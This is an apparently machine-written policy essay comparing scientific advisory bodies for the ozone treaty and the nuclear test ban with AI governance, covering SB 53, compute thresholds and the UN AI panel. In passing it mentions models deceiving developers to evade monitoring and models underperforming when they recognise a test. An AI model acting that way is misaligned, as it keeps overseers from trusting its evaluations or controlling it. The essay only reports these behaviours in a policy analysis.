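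The declarations are public. In one of them, a committee co-chair tells the UNEP Ozone Secretariat that his employer, a fire-protection consultancy, has an interest in the treaty's subject. The UN Panel on AI could adopt the same practice without excluding anyone who works for an AI developer.

### Where the ozone panels ran into trouble

Balancing interests on the committee did not work for methyl bromide, a gas that American farmers used to fumigate soil, mainly for strawberries and tomatoes. The producers on the committee had no substitute to sell, so they could only lose from a phase-out. The committee's first report, in 1994, was vague, and members accused one another of bad faith. A year later, most members thought a 50% cut was feasible by 2001, but a minority was split between those who thought a complete phase-out was possible and those who would accept a cut of only a few per cent.

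In 1997 the parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed that industrialised countries would stop using methyl bromide by 2005, except for "critical uses". A government could justify an exemption by showing that losing the gas would significantly disrupt a market. By 2003, the treaty's technical committee considered alternatives workable for strawberries and tomatoes. The United States relied instead on studies of its own growers' losses, some of them funded by California's strawberry industry, and warned that a refusal could destroy domestic support for the treaty. The parties reluctantly allowed it almost 10,000 tonnes for 2005. This comes close to capture, because the strawberry industry stood to gain from the exemption and had funded part of the evidence that prevailed.

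The difference between the two chemicals supports the view that business deserves much of the credit for the treaty. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, argues that large chemical firms such as DuPont and ICI shaped governments' positions, first against binding rules and later in favour of them. Dialogue Earth's *Technology was the key factor in saving the ozone layer* stresses progress on alternatives that began well before 1987.

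Both explanations account better for why governments could accept a phase-out than for why they chose particular limits for particular uses. The panels wrote their reports to inform those choices, and governments kept asking for more reports. The reports probably made the cuts faster and more precise, but they did not create the treaty, which already existed when the technology panel began its work.

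### The test ban and its seismologists

The nuclear test ban is a better comparison for the rivalry between the United States and China. In 1958, experts from East and West met in Geneva and agreed on a worldwide network of posts to detect nuclear tests. Within months, the United States presented new data suggesting that underground explosions were harder to identify than the experts had thought, and the Soviet Union objected to reopening the question. The 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but not underground, partly because the two sides could not agree on inspections.

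In 1976, the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts at Sweden's suggestion. Governments from both Cold War blocs and neutral countries appointed its members and asked them to work out how countries could exchange and combine seismic data. Their mandate excluded the most political question, which was whether the resulting system would be good enough to verify a nuclear test ban. With that question excluded, specialists from rival countries could keep working together through much of the 1980s, when their governments were not negotiating a ban.

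Seismic detection of explosions is well understood. Analysts can locate an explosion from the times its waves reach several stations, and estimate its size from the strength of the signal. An explosion pushes outwards in all directions, while rocks slide past each other in an earthquake, so the two usually produce different mixtures of waves. Small explosions are the hardest to identify, especially if someone muffles them by setting them off in a large cavity.

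The group tested its ideas in three large trials, which began in 1984, 1991 and 1995. In the first, countries mostly exchanged measurements that their own analysts had made. By the third, many stations were sending continuous recordings to a common data centre. Negotiations on a complete ban had begun in 1994, so diplomats could use a system that scientists were already running. The 1996 treaty provides for a seismic network that closely follows the two-level design of the third trial, with 50 primary stations that send data continuously and 120 auxiliary stations that send it on request.

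The seismologists therefore clearly shaped the monitoring, but there is much less reason to think they brought about the ban, because the Cold War had ended and Russia and the United States had already stopped testing. The treaty has not entered into force, because the United States and China, among others, have not ratified it. The monitoring stations operate anyway and have detected every nuclear test North Korea has announced.

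Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, credits American experts with a key role in spreading the idea of nuclear arms control. The experts were divided into factions but had some common ground against shared rivals. If that is right, AI researchers may not need to settle their dispute over loss of control before they can influence governments.

### Why influence is hard to prove

To prove influence by Haas's standard, a researcher has to identify the experts, establish what they believed, trace what they did, and show what states would plausibly have chosen without them. Comparing countries where the experts were active with countries where they were not makes the case stronger. Few studies can do all this. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, observes that most later research examines single cases and focuses narrowly on scientists. Researchers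 may also favour successful cases, as advisers do in their own accounts.

For AI, the best evidence would be a documented change of position, such as a ministry's drafts from before and after it received the advice. A citation shows that drafters knew of a report, but they may have added it to support a decision they had already made. Similar wording in a report and an agreement may come from copying or from an older source that both used. A participant's claim that advice changed the text is reliable only to the extent that the participant could observe the drafting.

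By these standards, the evidence for AI is still thin:

| Case | Evidence | How strong |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Citation of the state's expert group; a claim that the law also draws on the International AI Safety Report | Good for the state's group, moderate for the Safety Report |
| Chinese rules | Reported use of the Safety Report's risk categories | Weak |
| Shared list of risks across forums | Participants' impressions | Weak |
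| Computing thresholds | A technical measure written into law | Good for the idea, but not for any one report |
| Creation of the UN Panel | Expert recommendation, then a UN resolution | Good, though it concerns an institution and not a finding |

None of these cases includes a published record of a government changing its position because of an AI assessment.

### California and incident reporting

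SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report four kinds of incident: model theft or tampering that leads to injury or death, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control that causes injury or death, and certain cases in which a model deceives its developer to evade controls or monitoring. Deception counts only if it happens outside tests designed to provoke it.

Tanner and colleagues report from a dialogue at Brookings in July 2026 that these provisions draw on California's report on frontier AI and on the International AI Safety Report. The law's opening findings credit the expert group behind the California report. The International AI Safety Report probably influenced the law less directly, partly through Rishi Bommasani, who helped write both reports.

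SB 53 is a California law, but diplomats could use its definition of an AI incident as a starting point. Large developers already have to apply that definition, many leading developers are based in California, and the state has coordinated with New York on how to define an incident. Participants at Brookings warned that different reporting methods could make it hard to compare incidents across jurisdictions, and a shared definition could help avoid this problem.

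### Chinese rules and the shared list

Participants in the same dialogue said that the Safety Report's categories of misuse, malfunction and systemic risk appear in Chinese AI law and guide later work on tracking risks. The published summary names neither the speaker nor the law. China had a nominee on the Safety Report's advisory panel, so the categories could have reached Chinese drafters that way. But the categories are fairly general, and Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe had already divided AI risks into accidents, misuse and structural risks in 2019. A Chinese drafting document that cited the Safety Report would be much stronger evidence that the report influenced the law.

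The participants also thought different forums were converging on a list of risks, partly because of the Safety Report and the UN Panel's report. The list includes labour market disruption, biological threats, effects on personal autonomy, deepfake harassment and cyberattacks. The reports may have helped, but these subjects were also in the news, and Bengio leads both reports. The agreed texts only partly support this impression, since recent summit declarations became vaguer about biological weapons and loss of control.

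### Computing thresholds and the UN Panel

Computing thresholds are a clearer example of a technical idea entering law. Models trained with more computing power tend to be more capable, and regulators can measure that power by counting the operations used. Scholefield and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act classes general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as posing systemic risk. An American executive order of 2023, since revoked, required reports on models above 10²⁶.

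No international agreement contains a comparable limit. The treaty proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review set the main threshold anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a 10,000-fold range. Any limit would also soon be outdated, because better methods let developers train an equally capable model with less computing power. Some researchers suggest revising thresholds every couple of months, while the ozone treaty requires a review only every four years.

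The UN Panel is the best example of states following expert advice on AI. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) proposed an international commission to build scientific consensus, with the IPCC as one model. They warned that it would suffer from a lack of research and from attempts to politicise its work. Bengio co-wrote the paper with researchers from Google DeepMind and OpenAI. A UN advisory body later recommended a scientific panel, and the General Assembly created one in 2025. Many people had made similar proposals, so nobody can credit the panel to a single paper. States also agreed only to receive advice, which is much easier than accepting a limit on their companies.

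### What AI shares with the precedents

| Condition | Ozone | Nuclear tests | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A measurable quantity | Tonnes of each chemical | Strength of the seismic signal | Computing power, but not the risk itself |
| Available substitutes | For most CFC uses, less clearly for methyl bromide | Partly, through simulation and non-nuclear experiments | For some uses, but not for having the most capable model |
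| Few producers | Yes | Yes | Yes at the frontier, but others can copy released models |
| Rivalry between great powers | Mostly commercial | Intense | Intense |

The most serious problem is measurement. A tonne of a given CFC does the same damage whoever releases it, but two models trained with equal computing power can differ greatly in what they can do and how well their safeguards work. Seismologists can detect a large explosion from another country, whereas testing an unreleased model requires the developer's cooperation. Scientists can also estimate how much a cheating state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a cavity, but nobody can reliably estimate how far a model underperforms when it recognises a test.

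The ozone panels are a poor guide to limiting AI development as a whole. CFC users could keep their refrigerators cold with another chemical, but a government or company that gives up a lead in AI has no obvious replacement for it. An article in Issues in Science and Technology recommends dividing a large problem into smaller ones and starting where companies have their own reasons to help. For AI, preventing the theft of models might be such a problem, since every leading developer wants to protect its own. Rival engineers could compare defences in a working group, as the ozone engineers compared refrigerants, but they would have to avoid revealing their weaknesses and would need protection from antitrust law.

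The seismologists offer a more useful lesson for rival governments. Their Group of Scientific Experts included specialists from both sides of the Cold War, while the international network of AI institutes does not include China. A small American and Chinese group on testing methods could copy the seismologists' narrow mandate. Its members would compare test results for the same downloadable model, as the institutes did in their first joint exercise. They would not have to decide whether the model was safe or share anything about unreleased systems. Their governments could use the method if they ever agreed on a limit.
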